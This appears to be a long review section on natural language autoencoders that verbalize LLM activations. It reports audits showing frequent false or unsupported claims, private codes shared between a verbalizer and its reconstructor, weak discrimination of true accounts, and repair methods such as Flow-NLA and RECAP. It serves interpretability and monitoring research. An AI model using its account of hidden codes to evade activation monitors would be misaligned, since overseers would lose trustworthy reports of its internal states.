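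But that may not be the main reason. Even when Claude was supposed to write only falsehoods, it almost always quoted the last words of the text correctly, and an activation depends heavily on those words. Zhang and Turner trained another autoencoder on only the last paragraph of each guess, which describes the end of the text, and it reached an FVE of 0.67. A small true part of the explanation may therefore account for most of the reward.

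The very low rates of true claims may be specific to a small model and a small training set. In Anthropic's autoencoder for Opus 4.6, 64 percent of claims about themes, 28 percent of claims about named people or things, and 24 percent of claims about details were true. Of these autoencoders, it had the highest rates of true claims but the worst reconstruction, with an FVE of only 0.61.

### Does training add false claims?

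Lek and colleagues measured the usefulness and the truth of explanations separately. They retrained autoencoders for Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-12B and Apertus-v1.5-8B, and had a language model judge the explanations in three ways:

- To measure usefulness, the judge saw only the explanation and answered questions about the text, about how it continued, or about whether the target model would answer or refuse.
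- To measure truth, it compared each claim with the text and labelled it as supported, contradicted or unsupported.
- To measure writing quality, it saw only the explanation and counted unclear, inconsistent or repetitive passages.

A judge could do well on the questions even if the explanation gave only the topic. To test for more specific information, Lek and colleagues paired similar texts that had different right answers, such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book". They then compared how likely the judge was to give the right answer after reading the matching explanation and after reading the other text's explanation. At the start of reinforcement learning, the right answer was about 2 to 3 times as likely with the matching explanation. Within a few hundred steps, it was about 3 to 11 times as likely.

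The explanations also became less reliable. By late in training, unsupported or contradicted claims had grown as a share of all claims and of the text, by up to 11 percentage points. Lek and colleagues report correlations of 0.78, 0.96 and 0.90 between FVE and an index of defects in the three models. The index weights bad claims and bad writing equally, so the correlations reflect both.

The autoencoders that Anthropic released show the same combination of useful information and unreliable claims:

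| Target model | Questions about the text answered correctly | True continuation chosen from ten | Claims unsupported or contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.4% | 98.0% | 92.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 84.7% | 96.6% | 83.1% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85.7% | 98.2% | 76.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.7% | 99.0% | 76.4% |

An explanation can be both informative and wrong. In one example, the text said that Jonn Hart was the stage name of a singer whose real name was Di'Jonn Grizzell. The explanation correctly conveyed that the passage was giving somebody's real name, but gave the wrong names: "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell". The last column of the table includes claims that the text neither supports nor contradicts, and may include reasonable predictions about what comes next, so it is not a rate of proven falsehoods.

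Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat in their Claude autoencoders. Part of the disagreement may come from the definition, since they counted claims that the text contradicted, while Lek and colleagues also counted unsupported ones. The models also differ. In Zhang and Turner's ordinary run, true claims fell from 21 to 7.6 percent, which is consistent with Lek and colleagues' findings, but both of these studies used open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Anthropic has released autoencoders only for open models, so outside researchers can't apply their own judges to the Claude ones.

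Even a flat rate of false claims counts against the idea that reconstruction rewards truth. True claims mattered more than false ones in the deletion tests on Claude, so we would expect training to gradually remove the false ones. That didn't happen in any of the ordinary runs, perhaps because the reward applies to the whole explanation, so a false detail can survive if the rest is informative.

### Changing one claim at a time

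Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, tested how much individual claims matter in the released autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B. A language model changed one specific claim in an explanation to a false alternative and left the rest as it was. Dingeto then measured how far this lowered the score

r = (cos(ĥ, h) − c₀) / (1 − c₀),

where cos(ĥ, h) is the cosine similarity between the rebuilt and original activations, and c₀ is its average for mismatched pairs. A score of 0 is what chance would give, and 1 is a perfect reconstruction.

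The original explanations scored 0.84. Dingeto changed 1,517 claims, and only 2.1 percent of the changes lowered the score by more than 0.05. The share was 4.2 percent with a threshold of 0.02 and 1.6 percent with a threshold of 0.10. These figures depend heavily on the quality of the edits. Another language model that Dingeto tried as an editor often rewrote the surrounding text too, which made claims look about seven times as important as they were.

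Dingeto treats the 2 percent as a lower bound because the score isn't very sensitive. In a control where the activation did contain the topic, a related test recovered it only 28 percent of the time. Repetition may be one reason. The explanation of the couplet about the carrot mentioned a rabbit in several passages, so changing one mention would have left the reconstructor with the others.

Other changes to the explanations suggest that the reconstruction depends on the meaning of their content words. Paraphrasing an explanation preserved 89 percent of its score, and masking its function words, such as "the" and "of", preserved 85 percent. Masking the content words left only 4 percent. The content words matter together because they convey the general subject, but few specific facts matter on their own.

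Many of those facts may not be in the activation at all. Linear probes recovered specific facts about 6 percent of the time and the general subject about 18 percent of the time, after correction for chance. If the activation contains little information about a detail, a verbalizer that has learned to write detailed descriptions will often produce a plausible but wrong one.

### Identification and discrimination

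Denamganaï distinguishes two tasks an explanation might serve. Identification is determining which activation the explanation describes, and discrimination is determining which of several accounts of the same activation is true. Someone monitoring a model mostly needs discrimination, for example to tell whether the model is thinking about trademark law or copyright law. But reconstruction training compares the rebuilt activation with a single target and never compares a true account with a false one.

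To test both abilities, Denamganaï used the reconstructor of a released Qwen2.5-7B autoencoder as a judge. It turned each candidate account into an activation and picked the account whose activation was closer to the real one. This judge had an advantage over a human monitor because it had trained with the verbalizer and had access to the real activation.

The right explanation won all 320 comparisons against explanations of activations from other conversations. Denamganaï then had a language model write altered versions of the right explanation that changed one claim and kept 96 to 98 percent of the words. In one conversation, the only change was from "trademark" to "copyright". The original beat these altered versions 60.2 percent of the time, with a standard error of 6.7 percentage points over 35 conversations. The 95 percent interval, 47.1 to 72.8 percent, includes chance.

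The geometry explains why one word matters so little. Changing one token moved the rebuilt activation by about 1.6 degrees, while the reconstructor already missed the real activation by about 22 degrees. The movement was also nearly at right angles to the existing error. For perpendicular steps on a sphere, the new error e satisfies

cos e = cos 22° × cos 1.6°,

which gives e ≈ 22.06°. The extra error of 0.06 degrees matches the average that Denamganaï measured for rivals with one false claim. Substituting an explanation of another conversation added 23.86 degrees. A light paraphrase that kept every claim added 1.78 degrees, so the judge penalised a true account in new words far more than a false one in nearly the same words.

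There was still some sign of a preference for truth. The original won 60.2 percent of comparisons against fluent but false rivals, and only 48.0 to 50.9 percent against six kinds of random word swap. Denamganaï had expected the fluent rivals to be harder to reject.

The experiment had to assume that the original explanation was true. This is doubtful, because Lek and colleagues found that more than 90 percent of claims from the released Qwen2.5-7B autoencoder were unsupported or contradicted. Some comparisons may therefore have been between two false claims, which would tend to pull the result towards 50 percent. The clean separation between conversations doesn't depend on this assumption, and it shows that a test of identification reveals little about whether explanations are true.

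### Private codes and the independent reconstructor

For natural text, nobody has a complete list of what an activation contains. Dingeto therefore also trained small language models on stories built from a template. Each story gave a name, a place and an object, then a fixed sentence, then an activity and an ending. Dingeto recorded the activation at the fixed sentence, so it could contain information about the name, place and object, but not about the activity or ending, which the model hadn't processed yet.

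In one story, Mia was in a forest with a compass, and later juggled and found a bead. The explanation put Mia at a market with a mirror, and continued with painting and a shell. It scored 0.94. Dingeto changed each word in turn:

| Word in the explanation | Correct word | Drop in score when changed |
|---|---|---|
| Mia | Mia | 0.01 |
| market | forest | 0.10 |
| mirror | compass | 0.11 |
| paint | juggle | 0.14 |
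| shell | bead | 0.00 |

The reconstruction depended on three false words and barely on the true one. The activation couldn't contain the activity, so "paint" must have carried information about something else.

This could be a private code, but the table alone doesn't show that the code is private. Perhaps any reader of the explanation would draw the same information from "market". Dingeto tested this by swapping in an independent reconstructor:

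1. Train a second reconstructor for the same target model, without showing it anything the original pair has written.
2. Give both reconstructors the explanation and measure how well each rebuilds the activation.
3. Change one word and measure how much each score falls.

If both reconstructors' scores fall, the word probably has a meaning that the pair shares with other readers. If only the original reconstructor's score falls, the two models have developed their own convention. The test also detects relabelling, because a reconstructor that never learned the wrong dictionary can't undo the relabelling. Zhuo and colleagues used a similar check for translation systems, having every system translate each output back.

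Private codes appeared in all five runs with standard training, three on these stories and two on stories set in a marketplace. In the affected parts of the explanations, the original reconstructor depended on 53 to 89 percent of the words, while the independent reconstructor depended on 8 to 23 percent. The independent reconstructor still depended on true claims, so it wasn't simply worse at the task. The results hardly changed when Dingeto trained it on differently worded templates that gave the facts in another order.

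### Why released models look different

Released autoencoders have shown little sign of such codes. Denamganaï had an outside model rewrite explanations without changing their meaning, then measured how far the rebuilt activation moved. The median movement was 2.1 percent of the distance to the activation rebuilt from another conversation's explanation. Shuffling the words moved it by 15.2 percent, so the reconstructor depended on word order. One rewrite in twenty moved it by more than a quarter of the distance, and Denamganaï couldn't tell which ones would by reading them.

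This test, like the paraphrase tests that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran on Claude, could miss a code like those in the small models, because a faithful paraphrase would still put Mia at a market. Changing individual claims, as Dingeto did, is a better test for this kind of code. In the released Qwen2.5-7B autoencoder, so few claims affected the reconstruction that there was little room for a code in any one of them. This method could still miss a code spread thinly over many details.

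Denamganaï also describes an experiment by Anurin that comes closer to the test with an independent reconstructor. Anurin gave explanations from one released model's verbalizer to another model's reconstructor. The explanations remained usable, but the loss of accuracy cancelled about 20 to 60 percent of the improvement from reinforcement learning. Some of the improvement may therefore depend on conventions shared only by a verbalizer and its own reconstructor. Some of the loss, though, probably occurs because different models represent the same text differently.

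The tasks may explain much of the difference. Dingeto's stories all follow a template, so describing the general subject doesn't improve the verbalizer's score, and only the few words that vary can. Web pages differ in subject, style and final words, so a rough summary of these already gives a good reconstruction. Dingeto likewise concludes that the released autoencoder relies on the general subject because most specific facts are missing from the activation, whereas the small verbalizers misreport facts that are present.

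An experiment with Pythia-160M, a small model trained on ordinary text, falls between the two. Its verbalizer had to list words from the recent context in a fixed format. The reconstruction depended on 48 percent of the listed words, but only 6 percent were true. So ordinary text is not enough to prevent the pattern. The fixed format and the model's size could both contribute, and no experiment has separated their effects.

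### Whose knowledge is in the explanation?

A verbalizer's claim can be true without providing any information about the target model, because the verbalizer is a language model with its own knowledge. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem in two earlier methods in which a language model answers questions about activations. Patchscopes needs no training, while Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) trains the verbalizer on questions with known answers. Neither uses a reconstruction reward.

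They first gave the same questions to a model that could read the original text but not the activations. On a standard set of questions, such as which currency a country uses, this model averaged 64 percent with Llama 3.1 8B, the same as LIT and well above Patchscopes at 38 percent. With Ministral 8B it scored 68 percent, compared with 61 percent for LIT and 27 percent for Patchscopes. Success on such questions is not evidence that a method reads anything from the activations beyond the text.

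Li and colleagues then trained target models on biographies of invented people, which the verbalizers had never read. In one version, the facts matched the names, so a person's name suggested their country of origin. LIT named the right country 72 percent of the time. When they shuffled the facts among the people, accuracy fell to 3 percent, even though the target model had learned the shuffled facts. With invented names, countries and foods, both methods scored zero on every question.

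They also tested the reverse case, in which the verbalizer had learned about the invented people and the target model hadn't. An accurate description of the target's activations would contain none of these facts, but LIT gave the "right" answer 12 to 45 percent of the time and Patchscopes 24 to 50 percent. The lowest figures are close to chance, since each kind of fact had at most ten possible answers. The higher ones suggest that the verbalizer identified the person from the activation and supplied the facts itself.

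The failures are harder to interpret because the activations may not have contained the facts in an easily readable form, in which case even an ideal verbalizer would have done poorly. In a related test where both models had learned the invented facts, a linear probe trained on the target's activations was right only 18 to 38 percent of the time.

The problem could be worse for natural language autoencoders, which Li and colleagues did not test. The verbalizer and the reconstructor both start as copies of the target model, so researchers can't easily tell which information came from the activation and which the verbalizer added. If the verbalizer adds facts that the target model would associate with the subject, those facts may help the reconstructor rebuild the activation even if the target was not using them at the time.

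### Identifying a state without explaining it

The claims so far have mostly been about the text. Šekrst and Geld ask what a reconstruction score can show about other claims, such as why the model is in a certain state or what that state does. They divide explanations into identifying clauses, which pick out an activation, and characterizing clauses, which describe its role.

Their example is an explanation with two claims, that a state responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and that the state is the model deciding to soften bad news. The claim about the words may be enough to rebuild the activation. If so, deleting the claim about softening bad news leaves the score unchanged. Writing that the model is estimating the reader's social class would change the score only as far as the new words changed the rebuilt activation. The score doesn't depend on whether the model was softening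 bad news or estimating social class.

Šekrst and Geld contrast this with an earlier experiment at Anthropic. Researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and found an internal feature for Texas that became active before the answer, "Austin". When they replaced it with a feature for California, the model answered "Sacramento". If the model reached its answer through Texas, the replacement should have changed the answer in this way, so the experiment could have refuted that explanation. A reconstruction score doesn't test a prediction like this. A reconstructor that recovered only the concept of Texas would treat "the state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" alike, although only the first hints at how the model got from Dallas to Austin.

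One objection is that characterizing words do affect the reconstruction, as changing "rewarded" to "penalized" did in Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' steering experiment. Šekrst and Geld accept this but reply that the score measures whether a word moves the activation in the right direction, not whether it correctly describes the state's role. They interpret the deletion tests the same way, since false claims close to the subject mattered more than unrelated ones.

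The argument shows that an explanation of what a state does can be wrong even when the reconstruction is good. It doesn't show how often this happens, and its examples are deliberately simplified. A real activation might contain enough information about a computation's purpose that describing the purpose correctly improves the reconstruction.

The audits can't settle this, because almost all of them check claims against the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues state the same limit for their own results on false claims. Denamganaï points out that anyone with the conversation can already check what it says, so reading activations can add something only on questions the conversation doesn't answer, such as what the model plans. A verbalizer could be more or less accurate on those questions than on details of the text. It could be more accurate if the model represents its plans more distinctly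 than those details.

Šekrst and Geld suggest a test for individual claims in an explanation. A researcher edits the clause about a state's role and rebuilds the activation from the edited text. If the rebuilt activation doesn't change, the reconstruction score is no evidence for the clause. If it does change, the researcher can steer the model with the difference between the two rebuilt activations and check whether the model's behaviour changes as it should if the clause is true.

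## Attempts to repair the loop

In 2026, several researchers tried to make explanations of activations more truthful while still using reconstruction. Some changed how the reward measures a reconstruction. Others checked the explanations against the source text, or retrained the language model that the explanations describe. The approaches differ mainly in how much information they use from outside the loop.

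### What a single reconstruction cannot reward

Lek and colleagues traced one weakness to the fact that the reconstructor must commit to a single activation, although many activations may fit the same explanation z. Let μ(z) be the average of those activations. The real activation h and the reconstruction ĥ both have length 1, so

‖h − ĥ‖² = 2 − 2 h·ĥ.

Averaged over the activations that fit z, this becomes 2 − 2 μ(z)·ĥ. The best ĥ points in the same direction as μ(z), so the lowest possible expected loss is

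2 − 2‖μ(z)‖.

Only the length of the average matters. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point right, left, up or down:

| Explanation | Average activation | Lowest expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0) | 2 |
| "Right or left" | (0, 0) | 2 |
| "Right or up" | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.59 |
| "Right" | (1, 0) | 0 |

"Right or left" and "right or up" each rule out two of the four directions, so they are equally informative. But "right or left" gets no reward, because opposite directions cancel in the average. The example shows that the reward can miss information, but not how often this happens with real activations.

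### Flow-NLA

Lek and colleagues' alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation,

x = a·h + b·ε,

where ε is random Gaussian noise and a² + b² = 1. The reconstructor reads x and the explanation, and has to work out which part of x is noise.

In their example, the real activation points right, b is 0.6 times a, and the noisy copy is a·(0.55, 0.5). Without an explanation, "right" has a probability of 51 percent and "up" 44 percent. The best guess lies between them and has a squared error of 0.44. The explanation "right or left" rules out "up", which reduces the error to 0.008.

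The verbalizer's reward adds up the errors over a range of noise levels:

R = −½ ∫ E‖ε − ε̂‖² dλ, with λ = log(a²/b²) running from −8 to 8.

Here ε̂ is the reconstructor's estimate of the noise. When there is almost no noise, the reconstructor can recover the activation from x regardless of the explanation. It can again do little better than use the average when x is almost all noise. About 96 percent of the variation in reward between competing explanations came from the middle half of the range. With ideal reconstructors, "right or left" raises the reward by about 0.69 nats, or one bit, which is exactly the information it carries.

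Flow-NLA extracts more from the activation but adds no outside information about what the words mean. The relabelling argument still applies, because a reconstructor can translate a consistently false description back before it removes the noise. Lek and colleagues acknowledge that the new reward may still favour unsupported wording, and they leave its effect on truthfulness to be tested experimentally.

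They compared it with ordinary reconstruction training on three models:

| Target model and training | Questions about the text | True continuation chosen | Score for predicting behaviour | Claims unsupported or contradicted | Writing defects per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary | 79.7% | 97.6% | 74.9 | 83.7% | 1.63 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Flow-NLA | 80.3% | 96.6% | 72.9 | 71.9% | 0.99 |
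| Gemma-3-12B, ordinary | 84.2% | 96.2% | 82.4 | 77.8% | 1.38 |
| Gemma-3-12B, Flow-NLA | 83.8% | 96.2% | 84.8 | 60.8% | 0.89 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B, ordinary | 77.5% | 96.0% | 73.6 | 81.3% | 1.50 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B, Flow-NLA | 78.4% | 95.4% | 69.6 | 72.8% | 0.75 |

The explanations were about as useful as before, although two models lost 2 and 4 points on predicting whether the target model would answer or refuse. The share of bad claims was 8 to 17 points lower. Flow-NLA mainly stopped the explanations from getting worse during training, as bad claims stayed near or below their level after the warm start instead of rising. Most claims were still unsupported or contradicted.

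The derivation doesn't explain why false claims became less common, and the new reward may not be the only cause. Flow-NLA scores explanations with a running average of recent reconstructors, while the ordinary method uses the current one. Lek and colleagues also mention differences in how they ran the models.

An earlier version of the Flow-NLA reward compared each activation with 16 samples that the reconstructor generated from the explanation. It failed because the samples became too alike. Outside the 64 main directions of variation, their variance fell from 96 to 78 percent of the real variance, while FVE rose from 0.32 to 0.50. Flow-NLA avoids this problem because its reward only requires adding noise to real activations.

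A smaller change may be enough to improve the writing. In informal tests, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues removed the logarithm from their reward and used the negative reconstruction error directly. Training was slower, but the explanations were much better written at the same FVE.

### Two fixes that failed

Dingeto tried two other ways to strengthen the link between explanations and activations, also without outside information. In small models trained on templated stories, Dingeto changed the target model so that its activations moved closer to their own reconstructions. At every strength tested, this erased facts that probes had been able to read. Newly trained probes did worse too, so the facts had not just moved to another part of the activation. The model still predicted text as well as before.

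Suppose an activation holds the number 3 for the subject of a text and 1 for a detail, while the explanation conveys only the subject. The reconstruction is then (3, 0). Moving the activation towards the reconstruction makes the two vectors match perfectly, but only by erasing the detail from the model. Image networks trained to match two views of the same image collapse for a similar reason when they have no stop-gradient.

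In the other attempted fix, Dingeto left the target model unchanged and rewarded the released Qwen2.5-7B verbalizer for clauses that mattered to the reconstruction, using either reinforcement learning or repeated training on the best-scoring explanations. The reward rose with both methods, but the share of specific claims that mattered hardly changed, from 2.1 percent before training to 2.0 percent after reinforcement learning and 2.5 percent after training on the best explanations. These differences were within the margin of error.

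The verbalizer had learned to merge and rearrange its sentences. Suppose two clauses each contribute 0.03 to the reconstruction score, and a clause counts only if it contributes more than 0.05. Joining them produces one clause that counts, though it adds no information. Even if the repair had worked, it would not have selected for truth, because the false words in a private code also contribute to the reconstruction score.

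### Checking names against the source text

*Fixing Rewards for NLA to Reduce Confabulation* (2026) adds a second term to the reward, the share of names, numbers and similar details in the explanation that also occur in the source text. If an explanation mentions "Jake" and "17" but only "Jake" occurs in the text, this share is 0.5.

The experiment used an autoencoder for Qwen3.6-27B that had already gone through ordinary reconstruction training. Over 800 further steps, the share of matching details on new texts rose from 12 to 42 percent, while FVE stayed at about 0.41 to 0.42. Language-model judges preferred the explanations trained with the new reward 84 percent of the time. When the same judges compared explanations from before and after ordinary reinforcement learning, they preferred the later ones 55 percent of the time, which is close to chance.

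False details were therefore not necessary for the reconstruction, although the reconstructor had been relying on them. Replacing all the names, numbers and quotations in the original explanations with others of the same kind lowered FVE by 0.22, compared with 0.07 for replacing the general topics and style. Dingeto's much smaller effects came from changing one claim at a time, which leaves repeated or related details in place.

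Exact matching is a crude check because it gives full reward to an explanation in which Bob lent Alice a book, even if Alice lent it to Bob in the text. The reward also encourages copying names from the text, and it can't be used to check claims about what the model plans. Lek and colleagues had considered supervision from the source text, but warned that it would bias explanations away from what the activation alone can reveal.

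Outside judgements help less when they are used only to select among finished explanations. When Dingeto had a judge choose the most truthful of five explanations from the released verbalizer, the share of false claims fell only from 75 to 69 percent. The verbalizer rarely wrote a truthful explanation for the judge to choose.

### Training the target model to be readable

Dingeto's main proposal, RECAP, changes the target model so that its activations contain the facts an explanation should report. RECAP stands for "Readable Encodings via Co-trained Auxiliary Predictors". The predictors are small linear models that read an activation h and predict chosen facts y. They train together with the target model on the loss

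L = L_text + w · L_predictors(h, y),

where L_text is the usual loss for predicting text and w sets the weight of the added task. The facts come from the text, so the model can't make the task easier by changing the targets. The predictors also keep up with changes in the model. When Dingeto trained a model further without updating its probes, their accuracy fell almost to chance within 1,500 steps.

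In the templated stories, the chosen facts were the name, place and object. RECAP let newly trained probes recover these facts perfectly in all five runs and raised the text loss by only 0.001 nats. Dingeto then trained new autoencoders on these models. For the story about Mia in a forest with a compass, the new explanation gave all three facts correctly, and changing any of them lowered the reconstruction score by about 0.33. No private codes appeared in any of the five runs, unlike with ordinary target models.

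The verbalizers still made up details that the activation couldn't contain. In one run, none of 1,200 claims about the name, place and object were false, compared with 733 for the ordinary model. But 706 of 800 claims about the later activity and ending were false, about the same as before. These false claims had almost no effect on the reconstruction, so they were ordinary confabulations and not part of a code.

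### A weaker effect on ordinary text

Dingeto also applied RECAP to Pythia-160M, using ordinary text. The predictors had to detect which of 64 common words had occurred recently and identify the word eight tokens back. New probes then detected whether a chosen word was present with an AUC of 0.97 to 0.99, compared with 0.77 to 0.80 without RECAP. AUC is the probability that the probe scores a case where the word is present higher than one where it is absent.

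The text loss rose by 0.010 nats, lowering the typical probability of the correct next token by 1 percent. The 95 percent interval for the rise, −0.015 to 0.034, includes zero. With 512 words, the loss rose by 0.14 to 0.20 nats, lowering that probability by 13 to 18 percent, although Dingeto also gave the predictors ten times as much weight in those runs.

The choice of loss also mattered. In an early version with 512 words, the predictors scored well by always predicting "absent", since any given word is usually missing, and new probes could not read anything. Giving more weight to the rare cases where a word was present solved this.

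The explanations improved less than the probes. Across three runs with RECAP, 44 to 46 percent of statements about recent words were true, compared with 0 to 6 percent without it. In the run that Dingeto reports in detail, the reconstruction depended on 78 percent of the stated words, but only 44 percent were true, so at least a third of the words were false and still affected the reconstruction.

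Much of the missing information was available in the activation. A probe that found as many of the words as the verbalizer did was right about 80 percent of the time. A larger reconstructor, a direct reward for truth and several other changes did not make the verbalizer as accurate as the probe. For facts chosen in advance, the probe is therefore a better source than the explanation, and readers can use it to check the explanation's claims.

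RECAP's main limitation is that words Dingeto had not chosen were no easier to read than in an ordinary model. The benefit for the chosen words also shrank when training continued without the predictors, with the AUC falling to between 0.83 and 0.85 after 250 steps. When every tenth step included the predictors, the AUC was still 0.85 to 0.90 after 2,000 steps.

The model may also store a fact without using it. Replacing the activation that held the chosen facts changed the model's behaviour very little, so reading a fact with a probe does not show that the model uses it. Extending RECAP to plans or intentions would require correct labels for them, the difficulty Christiano and colleagues described in their work on latent knowledge.

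### Proposals without results

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased explanations only after training, to look for private codes. A proposed alternative is to have an unrelated model paraphrase each explanation during training, so that the reconstructor receives only the paraphrase. The paraphraser would supply an outside standard for which differences in wording carry meaning. It should disrupt codes based on spacing, word order or odd phrasing, much as added noise disrupted the hidden signals in CycleGAN's images.

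Using paraphrases in training would miss a code based on false details, as the paraphrase tests would. In CycleGAN, removing most of the hidden signal improved the translations only slightly, and something similar could happen here. Training on paraphrases would also make them less useful as an independent test afterwards.

Training the verbalizer with several reconstructors could make private conventions harder to maintain. Denamganaï points out that a verbalizer learns to communicate with one partner but then has to communicate with a human reader. Researchers who study cooperating agents usually address this problem by preparing the agents for partners they have never met. Adding reconstructors may not be enough, because they could all learn the same convention if they train on the verbalizer's explanations.

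A stronger version would reward the verbalizer only when a reconstructor that was not trained on the verbalizer's explanations can use them to rebuild the activation. That reconstructor would have to learn from other descriptions, which would supply the outside information. If those descriptions were false in a consistent way, like the warm-start data in Zhang and Turner's experiment, the reconstructor could learn the same wrong correspondences. The verbalizer might also learn to exploit weaknesses in a fixed reconstructor.

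Denamganaï proposes adding a term that compares true accounts with false rivals. One standard form is

max(0, γ − S(true) + S(rival)),

where S is the similarity between the real activation and the one rebuilt from an account, and γ is the margin by which the true account should win. If there are several rivals, the formula uses the one with the highest S. For the rivals with one false claim that Denamganaï tested, S was only about 0.0004 lower than for the original account. With a margin of 0.05, the loss would be 0.0496, so training would push the reconstructor to respond much more strongly to the changed claim.

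Denamganaï's experiment labeled the verbalizer's explanations true and a rival explanation false if its new content did not occur in the conversation. Training on those labels could teach the reconstructor to prefer the verbalizer's false claims to those in rival explanations. Checking the verbalizer's explanations against the conversation would avoid this, but only for claims that the conversation confirms or contradicts.

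For claims about internal states, Denamganaï suggests creating the state deliberately. A researcher could steer a model in two directions, for example towards two personas, while it reads the same conversation. The text would be identical in both cases, so it could not be used to tell them apart, and the researcher would know which state each activation came from. An independent test, such as judging what the model writes next, would still have to confirm that the steering had produced the intended state.
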